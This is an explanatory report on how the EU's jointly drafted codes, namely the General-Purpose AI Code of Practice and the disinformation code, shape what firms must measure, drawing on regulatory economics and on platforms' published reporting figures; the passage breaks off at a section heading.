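# How drafting safety commitments jointly with the regulated firms shapes what gets measured

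## What is a jointly drafted safety code, and what can it make firms measure?

A jointly drafted safety code is a written set of commitments that a public authority works out with the companies that will have to keep them, usually with advice from outside experts and campaign groups. A company that formally accepts a code by signing it is called a signatory. The European Union has used such codes for online platforms since 2016, and in July 2025 it extended the method to artificial intelligence with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "AI code"). The AI code addresses companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and place them on the European market. EU law calls these companies providers.

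These codes exist because the laws behind them are vague, partly on purpose. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run, how well to run them or which results should cause concern. The code fills part of that gap, so the people who draft it have a large say in what the firms measure. A common suspicion is that firms that help with the drafting will favour obligations that cost little and produce a simple number, and that catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a loss of human control over AI, will be left out because they are hard to test for.

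### Who holds the pen

Self-regulation means that an industry writes its own rules. A December 2003 agreement between the EU institutions, quoted in the Penguin Companion to European Union, defines it as companies, unions, associations and other private bodies adopting rules "amongst themselves and for themselves", often with some prodding from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Under regulation by command, by contrast, a public authority issues an order and firms must obey it. In one small example from the EU AI Act, every provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its model. *Article 56* lists the summary's level of detail as a matter for a code, but the Commission wrote the template itself, and the template applies to all providers, whether or not they signed the AI code.

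Co-regulation lies between self-regulation and direct regulation. A public authority sets the goal and supplies the legal backing, and the regulated firms help write the detailed obligations. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a think-tank brief on platform rules, emphasizes negotiation between the regulator and those subject to the rules. The legal backing matters at least as much, and it can come years after the text is written. In the EU's disinformation code, for example, platforms promise to act against false and misleading content. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, classes the code as self-regulation both when it began in 2018 and when the signatories strengthened it in 2022. It became co-regulation only on 1 July 2025, as a Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

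"Joint drafting" is also a loose term, covering arrangements that give firms very different amounts of control. The industry wrote the 2018 disinformation code, while the Commission encouraged, commented and pressed. For the 2022 version, the Commission first published guidance on what it wanted, and then platforms, advertisers' associations and advertising-technology companies negotiated the text. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, observes that the DSA has made it standard for private actors to write the codes, while the Commission's formal role is to get them to do it.

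The AI code was drafted differently. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, chose these experts to chair the working groups. They presented the drafts in their own name. The opening statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invites written feedback from participants and observers but leaves the writing to the chairs. The chairs did not have to reach consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that many participants disliked. The providers had their own workshops with the chairs and could refuse to sign the code.

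Outside the EU, governments have proposed a text themselves and asked firms to accept it. Two examples are the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. Neither text went through public comment, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the wording the companies supplied.

The comparison also includes two other EU codes. One is the 2016 hate speech code, a revised version of which entered the DSA framework on 20 January 2025 (Lacourt, 2025, *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*). The other covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes it as voluntary, with one section for providers and another for deployers, the businesses that use AI systems.

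| Code | Date | Who held the pen | Who could comment | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU hate speech code | 2016, revised 2025 | Platforms | The Commission, heavily involved | None at first; DSA Article 45 since January 2025 |
| EU disinformation code | 2018 | Platforms and the advertising industry | The Commission, among others | None |
| EU disinformation code, strengthened | 2022 | Platforms and the advertising industry | The Commission, through guidance in 2021 | None at first; DSA Article 45 since July 2025 |
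| White House commitments | July 2023 | US government | The firms, in private | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | The firms, in private | None |
| AI code | July 2025 | 13 independent experts | Over 1,000 stakeholders, providers included | AI Act, Article 56 |
| EU marking and labelling code | 2026 | Independent experts | Stakeholders, on the AI code's model | AI Act, Article 50(7) |

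### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

All of these codes are formally voluntary, but those backed by a law are only partly so, as the DSA shows. Article 45, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission and a board of national regulators to encourage voluntary codes. Where a significant risk concerns several very large platforms, the Commission may invite those platforms to help draw one up. The threat for systematic non-compliance is weak, since the Commission and the board may invite signatories "to take the necessary action".

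The pressure to join comes from other parts of the Act, as Griffin explains for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 35 requires these platforms to reduce the systemic risks of their services and lists taking part in a code as one way to do so. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of whether they keep the commitments they signed. Under recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, refusing to join without a proper explanation can point towards an infringement. When Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová acknowledged in a statement that the code was voluntary but also promised vigorous scrutiny of the company. Griffin concludes that participation is almost unavoidable for the largest platforms. Interface is a little more cautious, saying that staying out does not itself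 imply a breach but that the platform then has to explain how else it meets its duties.

Article 56 of the AI Act follows a similar pattern. The AI Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and independent experts "may support the process". After hearing from the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, the Commission assesses whether the code covers the obligations in the Act. The Commission and the Board confirmed the AI code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. A provider that does not sign the code must show compliance by other adequate means. Under Article 56, the Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafters had not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the code had been inadequate.

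Under Article 45 of the DSA, the authorities should aim for codes that contain key performance indicators (KPIs), which are numbers, usually with a target, used to judge whether a firm is keeping an obligation. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, codes should include KPIs only "as appropriate". The drafters of the AI code therefore had more freedom to leave numbers out than drafters of platform codes have under the DSA.

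### Does signing create a presumption of conformity?

Some commentators credit the AI code with more legal force than this. The entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in Kris Yotam's wiki says EU regulators assume that providers who follow the code meet the corresponding legal requirements. Lawyers would call that a presumption of conformity. It is an advantage in EU product law, where a firm that follows the relevant standard counts as compliant and an authority that disagrees has to make the case against it.

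Signatories of the AI code do not get this protection. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Only the standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity". The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the AI code came into use, so the stronger protection was not yet available.

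The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This clause, though often quoted as decisive, does not settle whether adherence creates a presumption of conformity, because a presumption that an authority can rebut is not conclusive evidence either. The contrast within Article 55 is the main evidence that it creates none. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the remaining doubt in July 2026 by stating that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The legislators reasoned that, because codes have such limited legal effect, the Commission did not need its power to approve one by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU, so they deleted that power. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's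 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Signatories do get friendlier supervision. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code, and refers to "increased trust". Day to day, this may feel close to a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act, but it would not be one in a dispute. The AI Office could accept that a firm had done everything in the code and still ask whether its testing satisfied the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, the date that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives for the end of the grace period.

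### What the law tells providers to assess

The strictest part of the AI code concerns systemic risk, which *Article 3*(65) of the EU AI Act defines. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into products that other firms build on it.

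This definition covers much more than catastrophic risk. It could apply to a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but also to one that discriminates against job applicants across thousands of recruitment tools, because it includes harm to fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss in euros, and a risk can meet it even if no test for that risk exists.

Article 55(1) then gives the providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

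- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
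- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Nearly every important word here ("state of the art", "possible", "serious", "adequate") needs someone to fill it in.

### Three levels at which a code decides what firms measure

A code can do this filling-in at three levels, and biological weapons make a convenient example to follow through all of them.

The broadest level is the risk category, the type of harm that firms assess under a code. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four default systemic risks in the AI code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. A signatory with a model in scope therefore has to assess the risk from biological weapons.

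The next element is the evaluation requirement, which sets how firms must test for the risk, to what standard, how often, and who does the testing. Commitment 3 of the AI code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, divides the analysis of each risk into five parts. For biological weapons, a firm would gather information that does not depend on its model (such as which steps in producing a pathogen most amateurs fail at), run evaluations on the model, work out how the harm could occur, estimate the size of the risk, and keep monitoring after release. A code can be much more exact, for example by setting how many hours testers must spend or requiring that some of them come from outside the company.

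The narrowest level is the indicator, which uses a number. The number could describe the model, as in a rule requiring extra safeguards before the sale of any model that correctly answers more than a given share of questions on laboratory procedure. A KPI describes the firm's conduct, such as the share of its releases for which it finished the biological tests before launch. The AI code largely lets firms choose the numbers that describe the model, since under Commitment 4 signatories specify their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

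A code may set definite requirements at one level and almost none at the next, so readers can learn little about what anyone will measure from the fact that it "covers" biological weapons.

### Two senses of "measurable"

The suspicion that firms prefer measurable obligations conflates two properties. A risk is assessable by the firm if the firm can test for it with methods it has or can readily develop. An obligation is checkable by the regulator if an outsider can verify, against a stated standard, that the firm has fulfilled it. There is no particular reason to expect the two properties to occur together.

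Commitment 7 of the AI code obliges a signatory to send the AI Office a report on its model, including how it assessed and mitigated systemic risk, before placing the model on the market. Even if the firm has no test it trusts for loss of control, and so can barely assess that risk, the AI Office can still check whether the report arrived, whether it came before the launch and whether it covers loss of control.

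The reverse happens under Commitment 4. A firm may carefully run decent tests of how much its model helps with a cyberattack, but it must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. The AI Office can see that the criteria exist and that the firm applied them. But if the code gives no guidance on how much risk is acceptable, an official who thinks the criteria are too lenient has no stated standard to judge them by.

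An official might need an afternoon to confirm that a report is complete, while the evaluations in it may have taken the company months.

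## Why might the firms' presence at the table change what is measured?

Anyone who writes an evaluation requirement has to know which tests exist, what they cost and whether they work. Most people with this knowledge work for the companies that the requirement will bind. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, treat this as a general problem of regulation. For example, after a run of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the American road safety agency had to find out how far heat, low pressure, poor tyre design or the vehicles themselves were to blame before it could write a sensible standard. Firms readily share facts that favour them, but other facts are harder to get because the industry as a whole does better if every firm withholds them. A regulator can try to get one firm to talk, and Coglianese and colleagues argue that this works best informally, since the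 other firms may punish a "squealer".

This dependence can shape a code even if nobody lies. If the companies have a decent test for one risk and none for another, they can tell the drafters exactly how to specify the test they have, and the drafters will be able to do little more than name the other risk. A company that considers a test feasible but expensive also has a reason to call it immature. Academics and independent evaluators can correct some of this, and the chairs of the AI code could consult plenty of them, but few outsiders know how much a test would delay a company's releases. Opening the process to over 1,000 participants doesn't necessarily help if firms disclose more in private.

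### Bargaining over signatures

A voluntary code that nobody signs embarrasses the authority behind it, so each firm can bargain by threatening to stay out. Economists worked out the theory for agreements on pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluting firm negotiating over how much the firm will clean up, when both know that legislation may follow if the talks fail. In the simplest version, the firm accepts any agreement that costs it less than the law would cost multiplied by the probability that the law passes. With a single firm, Segerson and Miceli find that some agreement always benefits both sides. The firm agrees to clean up little if legislation is unlikely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can reach the socially best level of cleanup, though this isn't guaranteed.

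When several firms are involved, each would prefer the others to do just enough to prevent legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examine this free-riding when a whole industry faces the threat. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, reaches a more pessimistic result, the "toughest firm principle", in which the firm that takes the most aggressive stance towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome for everyone.

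The AI code doesn't fit the pollution models exactly, because the AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign the code. This makes refusing to sign less attractive, but a firm with good lawyers may still prefer a vague law to a precise code. Such a code can therefore be at most about as burdensome to the firm as facing the Act without it.

Firms lobby legislatures too, so a weak negotiated code shows that joint drafting did harm only if the alternative would have been stronger. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby over whether a threatened law will pass. In the model, an agreement that improves welfare still emerges, and it is more efficient than the law would have been.

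### Current practice as the meeting point

When firms and drafters cannot agree on how long testers should spend on a model, an obvious answer is the time companies already spend, because they have shown it is feasible and have budgeted for it.

Lawmakers sometimes start from existing commercial practice on purpose. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of the American Uniform Commercial Code, in which Karl Llewellyn set out to build the best commercial practice into the law so that the law could serve as a model for refining that practice.

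The content of a code depends heavily on whose practice its drafters copy. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, drew on interviews with over 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies. He concluded that voluntary programmes stop violations that cost the company money or make no difference to its costs, and even some that are profitable in the short term, but that companies commonly ignore recommendations that go much further. A code that copies average practice will therefore tend to leave out the expensive measures. Copying the leaders gives a different result. On his web page, *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite describes industry leaders who take self-regulation "up through new ceilings" and then drag the laggards towards their standards.

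### Strict rules that hurt competitors more

Leading firms may even want strict rules. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

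One of Stigler's examples is a number in a rule, the weight limit for trucks. Every American state had one in the early 1930s, seemingly to protect the roads. Stigler compared the limits across states, allowing for road quality and for how many farmers owned trucks, and found that they were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks took the most business from trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

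Stigler probably claimed too much, which a retrospective in ProMarket lists first among his article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which a rule may improve safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

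*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when a dominant firm gains from a costly standard. In its model, the firm competes with a fringe of small firms. The standard makes the small firms produce less, and the price rises. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, which is more likely when customers have few alternatives. A mandatory product standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing and still exclude its rivals.

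AI evaluations fit this economic model only partly. Testing an AI model before release costs much the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, which is what moves prices in the basic theory. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the theory traditionally concentrated on variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. The danger for a small AI company would be that it couldn't afford to enter the market. The theory also requires the rule to bind rivals, and a voluntary code does that only if staying out is expensive.

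Stigler observed that leading firms don't always get their way. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

### When only one of two tasks gets a score

Once a code is in force, firms still have to decide where to put their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use schoolteachers to introduce the problem. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't capture.

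In the model, a principal (here the regulator) wants an agent (here the firm) to do two tasks. The agent puts effort *m* into the task that the principal can measure and effort *u* into the task that the principal can't.

1. The principal sees only a score, *x = m + ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ²*.
2. It pays *αx + β*, a fixed sum *β* plus *α* for each point.
3. Effort costs the agent *C(m + u)*. Only the total counts, so an hour on either task is equally tiring.
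4. The agent values the arrangement at *αm + β − C(m + u) − ½rα²σ²*. The last term is the discomfort of an uncertain income, and *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk.
5. One more hour on the measured task earns *α*. One more hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing and costs just as much. So if *α* is above zero, the agent spends every hour on the measured task and *u* falls to zero.

If *α* is zero, the agent still does some work, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point. The agent also doesn't mind how that work is divided and will follow the principal's wishes. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and ignores the score, however accurate it is. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely reward finishing on time. Such a reward would make the builder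 hurry, and the owner has no good way to measure attention to detail.

The result is softer if the two tasks don't compete hour for hour. In the general case the best reward is

*α = (Bₘ − Bᵤ · Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ) / (1 + rσ²(Cₘₘ − Cₘᵤ²/Cᵤᵤ))*

*Bₘ* and *Bᵤ* are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. The subscripts on *C* mark second derivatives, and the important one is *Cₘᵤ*, which is positive if work on one task makes the other harder. The best reward for the measured task falls as the tasks compete more strongly, and it can turn negative. If *Cₘᵤ* is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the principal should reward the measured task more.

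An AI company under pressure to report a model's score on a quiz about laboratory procedure might move staff to the quiz from an open-ended investigation of whether a model could evade human control. But its engineers may be able to use the tools they build for the quiz in the investigation too, in which case scoring the quiz does little harm to the investigation.

The analogy is loose, since the AI Office pays no wage. A firm with a good score instead gets an untroubled relationship with its supervisor. Firms would also shift effort toward the scored tasks if officials had written the code alone, so the firms' presence at the table matters here only if it changes which tasks get a score. As a remedy, Holmström and Milgrom show that a principal with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. In AI this could mean leaving routine tests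 to the company and open-ended investigation to outside evaluators.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator is negotiating a code with a firm. The regulator can include any of four obligations and wants as much safety as possible. If the talks fail, there is a 50% chance of a law that would cost the firm €20 million, so the firm signs only if the code adds no more than €10 million to its costs.

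| Obligation | Safety value (points) | Cost from scratch (€ million) | Added cost if the firm already uses outside testers (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Run a standard test of biological knowledge | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Report serious incidents within days | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pay outside experts to test for loss of control | 12 | 9 | 0.5 |

For a firm that starts from scratch, all four obligations would cost €18 million, which is too much. Outside testing is by far the most valuable, but it costs €9 million, which leaves no room for even the cheapest of the others. The regulator can have either outside testing alone, for 12 points, or the other three together, which also cost €9 million, for 13 points. It chooses the other three, and does so without error or regulatory capture.

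If the firm already pays outside experts to do this testing, the obligation adds only €0.5 million in paperwork. All four obligations then cost €9.5 million, which is under the limit, and the regulator gets 25 points. The expensive obligation stays in because the firm was already paying for the testing before the talks began.

A stronger threat of the law would also have worked. If the probability of the law rises from 50% to 90%, the limit rises to €18 million, and a firm starting from scratch will accept the whole list.

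The example has so far assumed that the regulator knows the true costs. If outside testing really costs a newcomer €7 million, the best package at the original limit is outside testing plus the biology test, which scores 17 points and costs exactly €10 million. If the firm claims that outside testing costs €9 million, the regulator chooses the three cheap obligations instead. The firm saves €1 million by exaggerating, and the regulator unknowingly loses four points of safety.

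Finally, suppose there are two firms with the original costs, a leader that already uses outside testers and a competitor that doesn't. If the regulator needs both signatures, outside testing drops out again because the competitor, Manzini's toughest firm, won't accept it. If the leader's signature is enough, outside testing can stay. And if the law effectively forces the competitor to match the leader, the leader has spent half a million euros to impose a cost of nine million on a rival, much as Salop and Scheffman would expect.

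### The case for drafting together

Advocates of joint drafting want firms involved mainly for their knowledge. In what Ayres and Braithwaite call responsive regulation, the authority begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures, up to withdrawing a licence, if a firm doesn't cooperate. One form of it is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own safety rules and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law.

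The case for including the firms rests partly on what insiders can find. Braithwaite visited an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company where three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when the visit was coming. He also found that large companies' internal rules covered more hazards than government regulations did, the opposite of what a theory of capture would suggest.

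Speed is another advantage. When researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, a uniform rule may take years, because every affected industry raises different objections. Under enforced self-regulation, all companies would have to write stricter rules at once, and the agency would keep negotiating only with those whose rules were too weak. Firms may also take their own rules more seriously. An executive of an international drug company told Braithwaite that if the company fudged its research results, it was the health department's job to find out, an attitude that is harder to take toward a rule the company helped write.

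Much of this depends on rules made for a single firm, whereas an industry-wide code has to suit all its signatories. The AI code combines the two by setting common obligations but letting each signatory write its own criteria for acceptable risk.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) defend rules that require planning and paperwork. Prescribing a technology works if firms are alike and their methods are stable, and prescribing a result works if the regulator can measure it cheaply. Where neither condition holds, the best option may be to make each firm analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them. American food regulators adopted this approach in the 1990s because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. Meat and poultry plants now have to identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each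 and keep records. The plants choose the limits, but inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

General-purpose AI seems to meet both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, since the technology changes quickly and the risk a model adds is hard to measure. A code full of documents and procedures may therefore be a sensible response rather than a sign of lobbying. But such rules can be weak. For example, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to plan how to use less of them but not to follow the plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that such methods are reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

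Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators and firms learn to cooperate when there are few firms, all in one industry, and the same people meet repeatedly. They warn that these conditions also make it easier for firms to win over, or capture, the regulator. The conditions describe the most advanced AI developers and the AI Office fairly well. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue. They designed this remedy for enforcing existing rules and thought that writing the rules would need wider participation.

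### Five predictions

If the firms' presence shifts a code in their favor, the final obligations would likely be ones that firms can meet cheaply and assess themselves, that the regulator can't easily check, and that carry little legal risk. Catastrophic risks would likely get less attention. Not every mechanism supports every one of these predictions.

| Prediction | Mechanisms that imply it | Reasons to expect the opposite |
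|---|---|---|
| Surviving obligations are cheap | Bargaining over signatures; current practice, if cost means added cost | Leading firms may want rules that are expensive for rivals |
| They are assessable by the firm | The regulator's dependence on firms' knowledge; current practice | A strong legal threat can push firms to develop new tests |
| They are hard for the regulator to check | Bargaining, since vague duties leave firms more freedom | A leading firm wants the regulator to catch rivals that fall short |
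| They are light in legal exposure | Bargaining, since possible fines are part of the cost of signing | A leading firm gains if breaches are expensive for rivals |
| Catastrophic risks lose out | Dependence on firms' knowledge; bargaining, if the tests are expensive; the multitask model, for effort after signing | Current practice, if leading firms already test for these risks |

Testing the prediction about cost requires knowing what the firms were doing before the talks. An expensive obligation that remained in the final commitments would count heavily against the bargaining theory if no firm had already been meeting it, but it is no evidence against the theory if the firms already were.

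Checkability is the hardest to interpret. A numerical target lets an official catch a firm that misses it, so a firm that bargains well might prefer a duty to "consider" a risk, contrary to the common suspicion that firms like simple numbers. But a regulator that understands Holmström and Milgrom might also leave numbers out, to stop firms from neglecting whatever the numbers don't capture. So if a KPI disappears between drafts, that proves little by itself. It is better evidence of the firms' influence if they asked for the deletion and a workable measure existed at the time.

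Looking at requirements that firms already meet can show whether they object to legal exposure or to cost. A company may willingly run a test as its own policy but oppose a code that requires it, since dropping the test next year could then be a breach. The cost of the test can't explain that opposition, because the company already runs it.

The prediction about catastrophic risks is the least certain of the five, because it assumes that firms find these risks the hardest to assess. If the leading developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, the same bargaining would keep those risks in the code and remove whatever the developers don't test for, catastrophic or not. The result could also differ between parts of a code. Loss of control might stay on the list of risk categories, where it takes only a few words, while the rules on how to test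 for it become vaguer with each draft.

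## What did platforms agree to count in the EU disinformation code?

The EU disinformation code provides the longest record for checking these predictions. Platforms and advertisers wrote it in 2018 and rewrote it in 2022, and in 2025 each signatory chose again which parts to accept.

### A first code without indicators

In 2018 the Commission convened a forum on disinformation and divided it into two groups. A Working Group of large platforms and advertising associations wrote the code. A Sounding Board of media organisations, fact-checkers, civil society groups and academics could comment on drafts and give a final opinion.

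The Board asked for "measurable KPIs" in July, according to a European Commission notice on the first draft. It was still asking on 17 September, when it met the Working Group to discuss a near-final text. The minutes, the European Commission's *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), show that the Commission also suggested KPIs to measure both whether firms had implemented the code and whether it worked. The Working Group's spokesperson answered that the group had already responded to the Board's feedback, accepting some comments but not others. Representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists left the meeting.

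A week later the Board rejected the code in *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-called Code of Practice* (2018). It found that the code had "no measurable objectives or KPIs", and so no way to monitor progress, and no tool for enforcing compliance. The Board did not consider the code to be self-regulation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla still signed the code in October.

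Some of the Board's members were not neutral, since broadcasters and publishers compete with platforms for advertising. But the Commission had asked for much the same thing and hadn't got it either. It had little to bargain with in 2018 because it had not yet proposed the DSA. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts roughly this outcome when legislation is unlikely.

### What the Commission then asked for

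The signatories published numbers in the code's first year. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) lists 2.19 billion fake accounts that Facebook disabled in the first quarter of 2019, and 314,288 actions that Google took in a year against EU advertising accounts for misrepresentation. The Commission credited the code with opening the platforms' policies to more public scrutiny than they had faced before.

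It complained that the figures were not enough to answer the question. Some of the advertising policies behind them dealt with unsupported commercial claims and deceptive business practices, which have little to do with disinformation. Figures on manipulation were global totals, so nobody could work out what a policy had done in a particular EU country. The signatories had also promised to choose an outside organisation to review their reports, but never managed to engage one.

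The signatories told the Commission that they needed loosely defined KPIs because their business models differ. The argument has some merit, since a search engine has no users' posts to label and a messaging service can't read encrypted messages. But under the loose definitions each firm reported in its own way, so the Commission could not compare their reports.

In response, the Commission called for two classes of KPI. Service-level indicators report on a platform's own actions and their results, using figures the platform provides. Structural indicators measure how much disinformation there is and how it spreads. The Commission wrote that service-level indicators would ideally come with benchmarks and targets. It suggested sampling known disinformation websites and tracking whether users engaged with them less and whether their advertising revenue fell.

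Eight months later, in its Guidance for rewriting the code, the European Commission (2021) listed twelve areas that service-level indicators should cover. They included funding for fact-checking, the staff working on the code, and how users interact with a false post before and after a platform labels it. But the passage on these indicators no longer mentioned targets, and it asked for enough flexibility to suit different services. The Commission had dropped the targets before the redrafting began, though its discussions with stakeholders in the intervening months may have influenced this.

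The Guidance asked for "clear targets and timelines" in one area, the extension of fact-checking to more countries and languages. In the 2022 code, that phrase appears only in the introductory remarks to the chapter on fact-checking. The obligation itself, Measure 30.1, is to reach agreements that cover all member states, and it has no deadline.

### From a commitment to a figure

Fact-checkers and civil society groups joined the 2021–22 revision, and 34 organisations signed the new code in June 2022. It has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. For most measures, signatories must report one or both of two kinds of information. Qualitative reporting elements are descriptions, such as of a policy or a tool. Service-level indicators are numbers, often reported for each member state. Representatives of the national media regulators drew up the reporting template in consultation with the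 signatories.

Some of the indicators are more demanding than the easy counts one would expect firms to write for themselves. *The Code*, published on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website, asks platforms in SLI 18.1.1 to estimate how much their design choices reduced the spread of disinformation and, as far as possible, to show cause and effect. SLI 21.1.1 compares how often users saw a fact-check with how often they saw the post it corrected.

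However, the service-level indicators require platforms to report numbers but set no target or limit for them. Many also allow exceptions. A platform that finds the fact-check ratio unsuitable for its service may supply "other equally pertinent metrics" and explain why. For manipulation techniques such as fake accounts, it must estimate their share of all activity only where this is "possible to compute". The Commission had wanted an indicator for the funding of fact-checkers, but platforms only have to describe that funding. Under Commitment 30, on cooperation with fact-checkers, the only number they must report is how many agreements they have, along with the countries and languages covered.

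Commitment 2 shows how the layers fit together:

- **Commitment 2:** prevent the misuse of advertising systems to spread disinformation.
- **Measure 2.1:** develop, deploy and enforce suitable advertising policies.
- **QRE 2.1.1:** describe those policies and link to them.
- **SLI 2.1.1:** report the actions taken to enforce each policy, by member state or language.

Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025, updated in June 2026, gives figures for SLI 2.1.1 by country, covering the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Facebook and Instagram together removed over 250,000 ads under three policies, on harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with votes or censuses, out of over 11 million ads removed for any reason. For the second half of 2024, Meta reported removing over 87,000 ads for misinformation, out of 5.1 million removed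 in the EU.

These figures show that Meta enforces such policies in every country on the list. They also give an Estonian journalist or regulator a national figure to ask about, which the 2018 code did not. But a rise from 87,000 to 250,000 could mean that there were more misleading ads, that Meta got better at finding them, or that it changed what it counts. To judge the policy, a reader would need to know how many misleading ads stayed up and how many people saw the others before Meta removed them. The indicator also calls for a separate figure for each policy, but Meta reports one figure for three policies combined.

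Figures within the report don't all match either. The opening summary gives over 6 million removals under the misinformation policy, about 24 times the total in the table, though the two figures may rest on different definitions. For Germany, the table lists over 23,000 removals under the three policies but only "over 21,000" removals of all kinds, which should include them. For Estonia, the same two figures are 2,700 and 700. Bulgaria is listed with over 1.5 million removed ads, about seventy times as many as Germany. Since the country rows add up to the stated totals, some figures have probably been placed beside the wrong country.

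Meta has also reported a figure that comes closer to measuring effects. According to its first report, 25% of Facebook users in the EU who started to share a fact-checked post gave up after seeing a warning, as did 38% on Instagram. In its next report, Meta put both at around 38%. These figures measure what users do, but some people would have changed their minds without a warning, so the effect of the warning must be smaller than the percentages reported.

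The European Commission has used such numbers to show that the code works. For example, it highlighted Google's statement that the company kept more than €31 million in advertising from reaching disinformation actors in the first half of 2023. Whether that is a lot depends on how much advertising money still reached them.

### How completely did the platforms answer?

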